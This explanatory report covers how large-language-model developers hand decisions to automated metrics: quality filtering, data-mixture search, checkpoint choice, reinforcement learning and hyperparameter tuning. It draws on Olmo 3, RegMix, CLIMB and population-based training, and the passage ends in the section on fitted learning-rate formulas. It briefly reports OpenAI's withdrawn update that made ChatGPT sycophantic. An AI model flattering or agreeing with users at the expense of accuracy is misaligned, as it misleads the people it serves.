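# Model development decisions already delegated to automated metrics

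## The decisions in building a model, and what it means for a metric to make them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training repeatedly changes them slightly until the program is good at predicting what comes next in its examples. Its builders must make many choices that training doesn't make for them, such as which text to use, how large the changes should be, when to stop, and which of several finished versions to release to users. They make many of these choices using a metric, a number that a computer calculates automatically and that lets them compare models or settings.

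A metric can inform a person's choice, but in a delegated decision it determines the outcome unless someone steps in. Delegation saves a lot of labour, and for some choices there is no realistic alternative. The worry is that most metrics in this field are proxies for things people care about but cannot measure directly, such as whether a model is useful to its users.

### From raw text to release

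Most companies publish little about how they make these choices. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, however, released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, along with a long technical report. The larger model has 32 billion weights, which is small by current commercial standards, but it went through nearly all the usual steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes them in order.

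Building a model starts with collecting text and discarding most of it. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed pages that were too short, too repetitive or not in English, which left about 39 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then gave each page a quality score, which determined whether the page was left out, appeared once or appeared several times in the training data. The team trained the classifier to distinguish explanatory answers and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, so "quality" here means resemblance to an answer or a chat. Nobody could read 9.7 billion pages, so there is no human judgment of each page to use instead of the score.

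The next decision is the data mixture, the shares of web text, code, academic papers and other sources in the training data. The Olmo team chose it using proxy models, which are small models that developers train to predict how a large one would behave under the same choice. The team trained about five proxy models for every category of data, each with 30 million weights and a different mixture, and tested them all. It used the results to fit formulas that predict test performance from the mixture, and a computer searched for the mixture with the best predicted average.

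Hyperparameters are settings that developers fix outside the training process. The best known is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that is too high makes training unstable, and one that is too low wastes computing time. Developers often choose a value with a sweep, repeating the same training with several values and comparing the outcomes. But much of the time they reuse earlier settings. The Olmo 3 base models kept most of their predecessor's settings, and Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that hosts and builds open models, advises starting from a proven recipe and changing only what a small test run has shown to help. Even this approach takes a lot of computing time. Hugging Face ran more than 100 such tests for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, and the tests and debugging together used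 161,280 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run.

Pre-training is the long phase in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of them. For the larger Olmo 3 model it took about 47 days, counting two shorter phases on selected data at the end. The metric to watch is validation loss, the model's prediction error on text that developers keep out of training. For a text of N tokens the usual formula is

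L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69. At one quarter the loss doubles to about 1.39. Lower is better, with a catch that Hugging Face points out: training on Wikipedia yields a lower loss than training on general web pages, because the next token is easier to predict, and the resulting model need not be more capable.

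Training software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at different points in training. Runs with different settings produce more of them, and the developer has to pick one or average several. When the Olmo team taught its larger model to reason in written steps, it tried four learning rates in parallel and compared the resulting checkpoints on benchmarks, which are standard tests with automatic scoring. It then asked each candidate a series of what it called "vibe-test" questions. It kept a weighted average of two checkpoints from different learning rates.

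Post-training turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and holds a conversation. It usually begins with imitation of good answers and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring method rates them, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The rating may come from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how people would rate a response, or from a simple program if the answer can be checked. The Olmo team compared maths answers with a reference and ran computer code against test cases. For open-ended chat, it had another language model score each response between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted blend of signals and acknowledges that the choice of signals and their weighting shape the finished model's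 behaviour.

OpenAI published that account after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning prone to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The account is also a good guide to the last steps before release. Developers first carry out offline evaluation, running a candidate model on fixed sets of test questions. The company treats the results "as a proxy" for usefulness. Expert staff also talk to the model. Some safety tests are gates, which a candidate must pass before it goes on to the next stage or to users. OpenAI then runs an A/B test, a trial in which randomly chosen users get different versions and the developer compares their behaviour. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. After the A/B test, people decide whether to release the model.

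The last column of the table below generalises from these three developers, and practice elsewhere may well differ.

| Step | Choice | Common metric | Usual decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | Which documents to keep or repeat | Score from a quality classifier | The score, within cut-offs that people set |
| Mixing data | Shares of web text, code, papers and so on | Test performance predicted from proxy models | A computer search, within limits that people set |
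| Setting hyperparameters | Learning rate, batch size and the like | Validation loss or benchmark scores in small runs | People, often starting from an older recipe |
| Pre-training | Whether to continue, stop or restart | Training and validation loss | People, within a planned length |
| Choosing checkpoints | Which saved copy to use, or which to average | Benchmark scores | People, from a ranked list |
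| Reinforcement learning | Which responses to make more likely | Reward model, answer checker or model judge | The score |
| Offline evaluation | Which candidates go forward | Benchmark scores and safety tests | People, with some tests as gates |
| A/B test | Whether users respond better to the new version | Ratings, preferences and usage | People reading the totals |
| Release | Whether to ship | All of the above | People |

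### Four degrees of delegation

Engineers who study automation have long treated it as a matter of degree. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design standards from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a human used to do, but also lists levels of automation from high to low. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed such levels in 1978 to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Their list had ten levels, but four are enough for model development.

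At the lowest degree of delegation, the metric only informs a person's decision, as when a researcher watches validation loss fall and decides whether to keep training. At the next degree, the metric ranks the options and a person picks one. A traveller might sort hotels by guest rating, then choose the third because it is near the station. The Olmo team's choice of checkpoints belongs at this second degree, since people put questions to the candidates after benchmarks had ranked them.

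Other decisions take effect unless someone objects. A navigation app switches to a faster route after a few seconds if the driver does not tap "cancel". A team delegates to this degree when it adopts whatever mixture its fitted formulas recommend unless something looks odd. Finally, the metric may decide without any human review. A spam filter deletes every message above a certain score, and the recipient never sees them. Page-by-page quality filtering works this way, as does scoring individual responses in reinforcement learning.

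The last two cases can overlap. If the written procedure allows a team to object but the team never opens the results, then in practice nobody looks at the decisions.

### Who still decides what

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) argues that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them. This fits model development well. People who stop choosing data mixtures by hand start choosing metrics and limits, and much of the decision moves into those choices. Three questions are therefore worth asking about any case of delegation.

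Whoever chooses the metric makes a large part of the decision before the search starts. When Ettinger and colleagues replaced their test suite with versions that emphasised question answering, maths or code, the same search procedure produced data mixtures that favoured the emphasised skill.

Another question is who set the search space, the set of options an automated method can choose from. In one round of mixing, the Olmo team fixed computer code at 25% of the training data and let the search decide only how to divide that share among programming languages such as Python and Java. The search therefore could not have shown that 25% was too much.

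The last consideration is who could overrule the result and whether they did, since an unused power to overrule doesn't change the finished model. In a small example from the Olmo report, the team used an algorithm to group benchmarks that rank models in similar ways, then moved a few tasks by hand to keep tasks of the same format together. Those groups informed later decisions about data.

### When the measure becomes the target

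Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. For example, if the authorities judge schools by the share of pupils who get at least a C in an exam, schools have reason to concentrate on pupils at the border between C and D, because raising a pupil from F to D doesn't change the share. Critics say British schools did this. The share then becomes a worse guide to how much a school teaches.

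In model development the same thing can happen without anybody gaming the metric. If a developer tries many candidates and keeps the one with the best score, the winner is probably good, but its score probably also overstates how good it is. Random noise alone can cause this. Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models through their tests three times each and measured how much the scores varied. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the standard deviation averaged about 1.5 points, while on MATH, a set of maths problems, it was about 0.25. So if several checkpoints score within a point of one another on GPQA, the top one may well be there by luck. As precautions, the team dropped the noisiest benchmarks from its averages and ran four others only after release, so that their scores could not influence the choice of base model.

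### A single choice and a loop

In a sweep over four learning rates, a metric is used once to choose among four candidates. If the metric is misleading, the worst outcome is choosing the worst of the four instead of the best.

In a loop, the result of one choice shapes the next round. Hugging Face recommends testing each change against the current baseline and adding it to the baseline if it helps, before testing the next change. After thirty rounds the model reflects thirty choices, and a mistake in round two is part of the baseline for every later comparison. The Olmo team also used a loop, optimising its data mixture in three rounds. Each time, it froze the earlier mixture and treated it as a single ingredient in the next search, so that it could add new data without starting again. In both cases people set up each round and could see the results of the previous one.

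A loop closes without review when the result of one automated choice feeds the next before a person has examined it. Examining the result has to mean more than reading the score, which the automated procedure has already taken into account. A person who asks the model a dozen awkward questions, for example, might learn something about it that the procedure did not take into account.

By this definition, reinforcement learning is a loop that closes without review every few minutes. In one of the main Olmo runs, a training step took about 1,000 seconds, and the updated model immediately generated more responses for scoring. But people tested the resulting model after the run ended. The loop is more worrying when it includes the whole run, so that software reads the final scores, changes the data mixture or the hyperparameters, and starts the next training run.

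## Experiments on choosing the training-data mixture

Researchers already run small versions of such a loop to choose data mixtures. Most use proxy models, as the Olmo team did, because training a large model on every plausible combination of ten or twenty sources would take too much compute.

People's guesses about which sources help are also not very reliable. OpenAI gave Wikipedia extra weight when training GPT-3 because it considered the text high-quality. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *RegMix* that ordinary web pages had a stronger positive correlation with benchmark performance than Wikipedia did. They also trained 64 models, each with a billion weights, on different mixtures. The mixture mattered much more for some skills than for others. Scores ranged from 33.0 to 43.4 on HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to a short description, but only from 32.4 to 33.9 on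 Social IQA, a set of questions about social situations.

### How a search works

RegMix's steps are simple, and later methods reuse most of them. Liu and colleagues started with text already divided into 17 domains, such as web pages, computer code and Wikipedia. They drew random mixtures of these domains, keeping the shares roughly in proportion to how much text each domain had, so that a tiny source would seldom get a large share. They trained 512 proxy models with a million weights each on these mixtures, using a billion tokens per model, and measured each model's validation loss on general web text.

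This gave them 512 pairs of a mixture and its score. They used these to fit a predictor, a formula or program that estimates the score of an untested mixture. A million estimates took less than ten seconds. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the best predicted scores and trained the large model on the result.

These experiments assume that mixtures rank in the same order by loss for a tiny model as for a large one, which Liu and colleagues call rank invariance. The tiny model will have a much higher loss on any mixture, but this doesn't matter if the order is the same.

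### An example with three domains

Suppose a developer has web text, code and academic papers, and trains three proxy models. The numbers here are invented.

| Web | Code | Papers | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 44 |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 36 |

The simplest predictor is linear, meaning that each domain contributes a fixed amount per unit of its share. If w, c and p are the shares of web text, code and papers, this formula fits all three results exactly:

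score = 50w + 40c + 30p

The developer now looks for the mixture with the highest predicted score. Moving one percentage point from papers to web text adds 0.2 points, and moving one from code to web text adds 0.1. These gains never shrink, so the predicted score is highest, at 50, when the mixture is 100% web text. Any linear formula has this problem of giving the highest score to a single domain, unless two domains tie.

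Suppose the developer then trains three more proxies on a single domain each, and they score 36 for web text, 26 for code and 16 for papers. The web-only model is 14 points below its prediction. A formula that rewards combinations fits all six results:

score = 36w + 26c + 16p + 50(wc + wp + cp)

Its maximum is at about 53% web text, 33% code and 13% papers, with a predicted score of 44.7.

The developer could instead have kept the linear formula and bounded the search, for example to at most 60% web text and at least 10% of each other source. The linear formula would then have recommended 60% web text, 30% code and 10% papers, which scores 44.5 according to the better formula. That is nearly as good, but the 60% and the 10% come straight from the bounds, so the person who set the bounds has more or less chosen the mixture.

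Liu and colleagues compared a linear predictor with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees and can therefore represent diminishing returns. They measured each predictor by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On 64 unseen mixtures for models with a billion weights, the linear predictor scored 0.88 and LightGBM scored 0.97. A linear predictor can thus rank ordinary mixtures fairly well and still be unreliable for finding the best one, as in the example, where it puts the first three mixtures in the right order.

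### Ways of making the search cheaper or better

The best-known early method is DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2023. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, give its update rule. The developer first trains a reference model on equal shares of every domain. A proxy model then trains on shares that change as it goes along, and the software raises the share of any domain where the proxy's loss is still above the reference model's:

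new share of domain j ∝ old share × exp(η × max(L − R, 0))

L is the proxy's loss on domain j, R is the reference model's loss there, and η sets how fast the shares move. The sign ∝ means that the software rescales the shares to add up to one. The large model's mixture is the average of the shares over the whole run. DoReMi needs only two extra training runs and doesn't use benchmarks to calculate the mixture. Liu and colleagues report that RegMix matched or beat DoReMi with a tenth of the computation.

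Data mixing laws, from Ye and colleagues in 2024, go back to fitting a formula, but one with diminishing returns built in. The predicted loss on domain i is

L(i) = c(i) + b(i) × exp(−Σ A(i,j) p(j))

where p(j) is the share of domain j and A(i,j) measures how much text from domain j helps with domain i. Each additional bit of helpful text reduces the loss by less than the bit before. The developer needs at least one more training run than there are domains to estimate all these numbers.

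Both methods start from labelled domains, but most web text has no labels. In *CLIMB*, an Nvidia project, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used software to group web documents by similarity of meaning into 1,000 clusters and then merge these into about twenty. The software then searched for a mixture in three rounds. It trained proxies on 64 mixtures, fitted a predictor, chose 32 more mixtures from the region that looked promising, refitted the predictor, and chose a final 16. This loop runs without human review, although it has only three rounds and ends with a short list of percentages that a person can read before paying for the large run.

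Diao and colleagues continued training a billion-parameter model on each method's mixture. The average benchmark score was 60.4 with CLIMB, 59.4 with RegMix, 59.2 with DoReMi and 57.9 with a random mixture. CLIMB's search targeted only three of the six benchmarks, but CLIMB also scored highest on the other three. Doubling the number of proxy models raised CLIMB's average to 61.1.

Another way to save compute is to let the software decide how much each experiment should use. Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixture Optimization*, have the software choose the mixture, the size of the proxy model and the length of its training together. Their predictor estimates its own uncertainty, so the software can use compute where a result would be most informative. To compare strategies with less compute, they built a simulator from 472 real training runs, with models of 20 million to a billion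 weights. Their method was 2.6 times as fast as an existing method of the same family and 3.3 times as fast as random search. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), who present a competing method in *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, object that these results stop at a billion weights and that the method of Yen, Siah and colleagues beat a standard baseline only when all the data came from the largest models.

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, get by with a single proxy model. They give each domain a weight in the training loss and adjust these weights while the proxy trains. The adjustment depends on gradients, which describe how a small change to the model's weights would change a loss:

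change in the weight of domain j ∝ (gradient of validation loss) · (gradient of training loss on domain j)

The dot product is positive when a training step on domain j would also reduce the validation loss, and the domain's weight then goes up. If the step would increase the loss, the weight goes down. Tan and colleagues report that their search took 1.3 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), compared with 71.9 for CLIMB and 720.5 for RegMix. The resulting billion-parameter models averaged 48.2, 47.5 and 47.2 respectively over 14 benchmarks, so the saving in computation is much more impressive than the gain in quality.

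The drawback of this faster approach is that gradients require a target that changes smoothly. Benchmark accuracy doesn't change smoothly, because each answer is either right or wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest using the model's loss on good answers instead, which means optimising a proxy for the benchmark, which is itself a proxy.

### Merged models in place of trained proxies

Two methods from 2026 avoid training a proxy for every mixture. The developer trains one specialised copy of the same starting model per domain, then averages the copies' weights in the proportions of a candidate mixture. The merged model serves as the proxy for that mixture. Testing another mixture takes almost no time beyond running the benchmarks, so the developer can score candidates directly on the tasks of interest.

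In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that merging the weights of models trained on separate domains is nearly equivalent to training one model on a mixture of those domains, as long as training is short and every copy starts from the same weights. To a first approximation, training on a mixture changes the weights by the average of the changes each domain would cause alone. The two differ because training on one domain also changes how the model responds to another, a second-order effect. They trained full models on 12 mixtures and compared the results with the predictions from merged models. The rank correlation was 0.92 overall, 0.80 for code and 0.72 for language understanding.

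Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, also had an unusually good human opponent. The company's data team had tuned a mixture by hand over many experiments and used it for an earlier flagship model. In a 200-billion-token training phase, the average scores came out like this:

| Mixture | Average score |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the available text | 54.2 |
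| Tuned by hand | 57.9 |
| RegMix, adapted | 58.1 |
| MergeMix | 58.4 |

The half-point gain over the experts is small, and the team gives no estimate of how much the scores would vary across repeated runs. The stronger result is that software matched careful human work while using about a hundredth as many training tokens for the search, 20 billion instead of 2 trillion. In the mixture that averaged 58.4, software chose the shares of four broad domains and people chose the shares within each. When software made both choices, the average was 58.2.

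*Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeMix, which works in much the same way. The team, mostly based at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, trained 96 reference models on random mixtures and ranked each method's final model against them separately on general language, code and maths. The best DeMix mixture had an average rank of 24.0, compared with 27.7 for the best version of CLIMB and 28.0 for the best version of RegMix, both of which used about twice as much training. DeMix's rank improved as the number of merged proxies rose from 56 to 224, then worsened to 27.7 with 448. Li and colleagues suspect that the predictor had begun to fit noise.

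### Searches that lose to equal shares

These results come from researchers presenting their own methods, and each new method tends to beat the earlier ones. Chen, Hu and colleagues also proposed a method, but they first tested existing methods against the simplest alternative, giving every domain an equal share. They trained models with 160 million weights on six combinations of sources and compared average perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the validation loss, and a perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

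| Method | Combinations, out of six, on which it beat equal shares | Worst result relative to equal shares (positive is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Trying ten mixtures and keeping the best | 4 | +0.5 |
| Data mixing laws | 4 | +1.6 |
| Skill-It | 5 | +0.6 |
| DoReMi | 3 | +6.9 |
| DoGE | 1 | +1.8 |
| Aioli (their own) | 6 | −0.2 |

Skill-It and DoGE also change the data shares during training. None of the older methods beat equal shares every time, even though all of them used extra training runs that equal shares didn't need.

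The searches did even worse when the team learned the mixtures on shortened runs, as a developer with a limited budget would. With all seven sources combined, data mixing laws then led to a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for equal shares.

Chen, Hu and colleagues found that the formulas were accurate. When fitted to full training runs, the data mixing law explained 99% of the variation in loss. The errors came from how the methods that adjust shares during training estimated the numbers in their formulas, such as how much training on code helps with web text. Aioli therefore measures these effects during the main run. It gave a small but consistent improvement in perplexity, averaging 0.27 points.

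This comparison puts the searches at some disadvantage. It scores every method on loss averaged equally over the domains, which seems likely to favour equal shares, while DoReMi aims to reduce the worst lag in any domain. The models were also tiny, and the test did not include RegMix or CLIMB. But Li and colleagues included both and still found that a uniform mixture, with an average rank of 36.7, beat one version of RegMix, which had 38.0. Wang and colleagues found the opposite, with simple sampling more than three points behind every alternative. However, their "uniform" baseline sampled text in proportion to how much there was, rather than in equal shares. Developers who read that a search beats simple sampling therefore need to know which kind of simple sampling was used.

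### Small proxies, maths and code

RegMix provides strong evidence for rank invariance, but that evidence concerns loss on general web text, and the benchmarks Liu and colleagues chose for further tests included no mathematics or programming. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues worry that a small proxy model cannot learn hard reasoning examples and so gains little from them, in which case a search based on the proxy would include too few of these examples in the large model's training data.

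Li and colleagues tested something close to this with their 96 reference models, varying how long the proxies trained but not their size. On maths, proxies trained on 2 billion tokens had a rank correlation of 0.85 across all the mixtures, but −0.20 among the best quarter. This suggests that short runs can separate a mixture with hardly any maths from one with plenty, but can't choose between two good mixtures, which a search has to do. Training each proxy on 12 billion tokens raised the correlation in the best quarter to 0.97, but took six times the compute. Merged models also reached 0.97 with about as much compute as the short runs, although on general language their correlation within the best quarter was zero.

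Tan and colleagues advise caution with any proxy below 500 million weights, even though their headline result used a proxy with one million. In their experience with industrial data at the Chinese company Tencent, small proxies gave very noisy mixtures, including when they used RegMix. They also report that most current methods tend to concentrate the whole mixture on one or a few sources. Mathematical penalties against this worked on clean academic data but not very well in practice, so they recommend a hard cap instead, such as repeating no source more than three times. This is the same remedy as the bounds in the three-domain example. They publish no figures for these claims, so the only evidence is their own account, though it is somewhat more credible because people rarely volunteer problems with their own method.

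### The target decides which mixture wins

Diao and colleagues ran their search with different targets and got different mixtures. For general reasoning, most of the weight went to four clusters. When the target was humanities questions, two other clusters became important, one of which was also important for science and engineering questions. Wang and colleagues let the user set the target by supplying a formula for combining the scores. In their experiments, training on almost nothing but code gave the best code performance, while a blend of maths, instruction examples and web text gave the best maths performance.

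A small change in how a team weights its scores can nearly erase one mixture's lead over another. In the DeMix comparison, the winning mixture ranked 46th on general language, 12th on code and 14th on maths, while the uniform mixture ranked 9th, 44th and 57th. Li and colleagues weighted the three skills equally, so DeMix won easily, with an average rank of 24.0 against 36.7. If they had given general language half the weight and the other two a quarter each, the averages would have been almost equal, at 29.5 and 29.75. Developers can't determine the right weighting by experiment, because it depends on what the model is for.

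An automatic quality filter also narrows the choice of data before any search begins. Diao and colleagues had a large language model grade a million texts for overall quality, educational value, informational value and advertising, then trained small classifiers to imitate the grades on a scale from 1 to 5. They removed clusters that scored below 3.0. They call this threshold relatively loose, but it cut the 1,000 clusters to 240. The search could not consider the other 760, however useful they might have been.

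### Behaviour that nobody scored

These experiments all measure loss or benchmark scores, mostly for common-sense reasoning, factual knowledge, maths and code. They are fairly good evidence that a well-designed search can improve the scores it targets, and sometimes related ones. The main comparisons between mixtures do not measure whether the resulting models flatter users, state falsehoods confidently or treat some groups of people worse than others.

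The mixture could plausibly affect such things. In the CLIMB search for general reasoning, most clusters ended up with a weight close to zero, partly because the team deliberately sampled lopsided mixtures. The model had already been trained on 10 trillion tokens of other text, so it would still have known something about the missing topics, but its last 40 billion tokens came mainly from four clusters. Diao and colleagues ran TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, when they compared their finished models with other companies'. Their smaller model had the highest overall average of the three models in its comparison but the lowest TruthfulQA score, while their larger model ranked first of four on both. Those models differ in far more than their data mixtures, so the scores are weak evidence about the effect of the search. Measuring that effect would require running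 TruthfulQA on otherwise identical models trained on the searched mixture and on a random one.

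## Experiments on setting hyperparameters

The shares in a data mixture are one kind of hyperparameter, but researchers had been automating the choice of simpler ones for years. Two of the most important in pre-training are the learning rate and the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each change to its weights. Choosing them seems like the safest decision to hand over to a metric, because each is a single number and a person can quickly check the result of a search.

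### Grids, random draws and Bayesian optimisation

In a grid search, a person lists a few values for each hyperparameter and software tries every combination. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used eight learning rates and eight batch sizes, which makes 64 combinations. A third hyperparameter with eight values would raise the number to 512.

Random search draws each combination of hyperparameters at random from ranges that a person has set. It often wastes fewer runs than a grid search. A grid of eight learning rates and eight batch sizes takes 64 runs, and if batch size turns out to matter little, the software has run nearly the same eight experiments eight times. With random search, the same 64 runs test 64 different learning rates.

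Unlike either of these methods, Bayesian optimisation uses early results to decide what to try next. The software fits a predictor to the runs so far, as in the mixture searches, and the predictor also estimates its own uncertainty. The software then tries a setting with a good predicted score or one whose score is very uncertain, adds the result and fits the predictor again. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) reviews earlier comparisons and reports that Bayesian methods beat random search on a few benchmark tasks but did no better when there were many hyperparameters. Bayesian methods also take longer, because each choice has to wait for earlier runs to finish.

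### Dropping weak candidates early

The basic versions of these methods train every candidate to the end, even those that are clearly doing badly. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) proposed using successive halving instead. The software trains all candidates briefly, discards the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left.

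Li, Jamieson and colleagues usually kept the best third instead of the best half. With 81 settings, the count goes like this:

| Round | Settings in training | Units of training for each | Cost of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units. Training all 81 settings for 81 units each would take 6,561 units, about 16 times as much. The table counts every round in full, as if training restarted each time. If the software continued each run from a checkpoint, the total would fall to 297.

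The first round can discard a setting that starts slowly but would finish well. Hyperband, the method that Li, Jamieson and colleagues propose, reduces this risk by running the procedure five times, in versions ranging from the one in the table to one that trains just five settings to the end. In their tests on three sets of images, it was more than 20 times as fast as random search. On one set, photographs of house numbers, a Bayesian method that also stopped weak runs early did better. On the other two, running only the most aggressive version beat everything else, including full Hyperband, so early rankings must have been a good guide there.

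Hyperband also found settings that were competitive with those chosen by people. On a standard set of small photographs, a model with these settings misclassified 17.0% of test images, compared with 18% for the best published result from a human expert using the same model design. Another team had reported 15.0% with Bayesian optimisation, but Li, Jamieson and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

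### Changing the settings during training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, went a step further. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, let software change the hyperparameters while the models were training. The cycle works as follows:

1. Train a population of models in parallel, each with different settings.
2. After a certain number of steps, rank them by a metric.
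3. Replace each model in the bottom fifth with a copy of one from the top fifth, including both its weights and its settings.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random.
5. Continue training, then go back to step 2.

A model performing poorly with a learning rate of 0.001 might copy the weights of a better one with a rate of 0.002, and then continue training at 0.0024 or 0.0016. The details varied between experiments. In translation, for example, a model copied another, chosen at random, only if a statistical test showed that the other was better.

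| Task | Models in the population | Metric | Baseline | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels in a 3D world | 40 | Score as % of human score | 93 | 106 |
| Four Atari games | 80 | Score as % of human score | 147 | 181 |
| Six small StarCraft II tasks | 30 | Score as % of human score | 36 | 39 |
| English-to-German translation | 32 | BLEU (overlap with human translations) | 22.30 | 22.65 |
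| Generating small images | 45 | Inception score (a classifier's rating of the images) | 6.45 | 6.89 |

For the games, the baseline was random search with the same number of models. For translation, the baseline was settings that people had tuned heavily by hand and with Bayesian optimisation, so even a small gain is respectable. Much of the benefit came from letting settings change during training. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained models on DeepMind Lab with the final settings fixed from the start, the models did worse. Populations of ten or fewer gave poorer and less consistent results, because the method always copies the current leaders and can get stuck with an early leader.

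By the definition used here, this loop closes without review. In the translation experiment, the software could replace a model every 2,000 steps out of 400,000, which allows about 200 rounds of selection before anyone looks at the result. One of the method's attractions is that the metric can be any number that software can calculate, not just the loss.

The team knew this could inflate its results. In the image experiment, it used one classifier to select models and another to compute the reported score, because selecting on the reported score might have fitted the models to it. In the translation experiment, BLEU rose by 0.52 on the sentences used for selection but by only 0.35 on a separate test set. Selection may explain some of that gap, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

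### Tuning a small model and copying its settings

Training 40 copies of a large language model to compare hyperparameters is too expensive, and even ten full runs would multiply the cost of pre-training by ten. As with data mixtures, developers therefore search for good settings on a small proxy model, then transfer them to the large one.

Hyperparameters copied from a small model can make a larger one fail to train. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tuned a translation model and copied its hyperparameters to one four times as wide, where width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. The wider model's training diverged, meaning that its loss blew up instead of falling.

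The reason is mostly arithmetic. Each value in a layer is a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before. Adam, the most common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights), changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, however large or small the gradient is. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so after one step

change in the sum ≈ width × learning rate × size of a typical input

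Suppose that 0.008 is the best learning rate at width 256. The width times the learning rate is then about 2. At width 4,096 the same rate gives about 33, and each step changes the layer's output sixteen times as much. To get back to 2, the developer has to lower the rate in proportion to the width:

0.008 × 256 / 4,096 = 0.0005

This is the central rule of maximal update parametrisation, which adjusts a model's settings as the model gets wider. Other parts of the model need other rules. The learning rate for the input layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, stays the same, because lowering it too would mean that a wide model hardly learned those numbers. The output layer starts with smaller random weights. A developer who follows all the rules can run a search at a small width and convert the best settings it finds to any larger width.

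Some separate evidence supports treating the parts differently. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports the best learning rate for each part of models with 500 million to 4 billion weights. Over this range, the best rate for the hidden layers, those between input and output, fell steadily from 0.00105 to 0.00038, while the best rate for the input layer varied between about 0.0008 and 0.0020 with no clear trend.

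Yang, Hu and colleagues tested their method on a model of the GPT-3 design with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. The proxy had about 40 million weights and a width of 256. Their random search trained the proxy 467 times: 350 runs used 4 billion tokens each, and 117 used 16 billion each. The runs processed about 3.3 trillion tokens in total, 11 times as many as the large model's 300 billion, but each token took 1/168 as much compute. The search therefore used about 7% as much compute as the main run.

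The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. Its benchmark results were comparable to those of the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights, which is twice as large.

However, the team reports two flaws in the comparison. The new baseline run mistakenly used a different way of representing word positions. The team also trained the tuned model at a higher numerical precision, because the first attempts kept diverging, which it traced to very small numbers being rounded to zero. It didn't have the resources to repeat the baseline at the higher precision. The lower loss may therefore not be due entirely to the better settings.

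A smaller experiment on translation gives a cleaner comparison. The team repeated the whole search 25 times with a fixed amount of compute, enough to test either five settings on the full model (direct tuning) or 64 on a version a quarter as wide (transfer). The median BLEU score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with transfer, and the 25th-percentile scores were 33.62 and 35.27. Transfer improved the typical result slightly and made a bad result much less likely.

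People kept a fairly large role in the GPT-3 experiment. They used the results of the random search, ranked by loss, to choose the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights. They left most of the other settings at their defaults because those settings hardly affected the loss.

### Formulas fitted to many training runs

Instead of deriving rules from the arithmetic of a network, developers can train many models, find the best settings for each and fit a curve. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek LLM in 2024. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey with later updates, gives its formulas as

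learning rate = 0.3118 × C^(−0.125)

batch size = 0.2920 × C^0.3271

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run. Ten times as much compute lowers the learning rate by a quarter and roughly doubles the batch size. DeepSeek's scaling experiments covered eight budgets between 10^17 and 3 × 10^20 operations, with ten combinations of model size and data at each.

Li, Zheng and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company StepFun, did the same thing on a much larger scale. They trained 3,700 models, using nearly a million processor-hours and about 100 trillion tokens. Their formulas, which they call Step Law, separate the number of weights N from the number of training tokens D:

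learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

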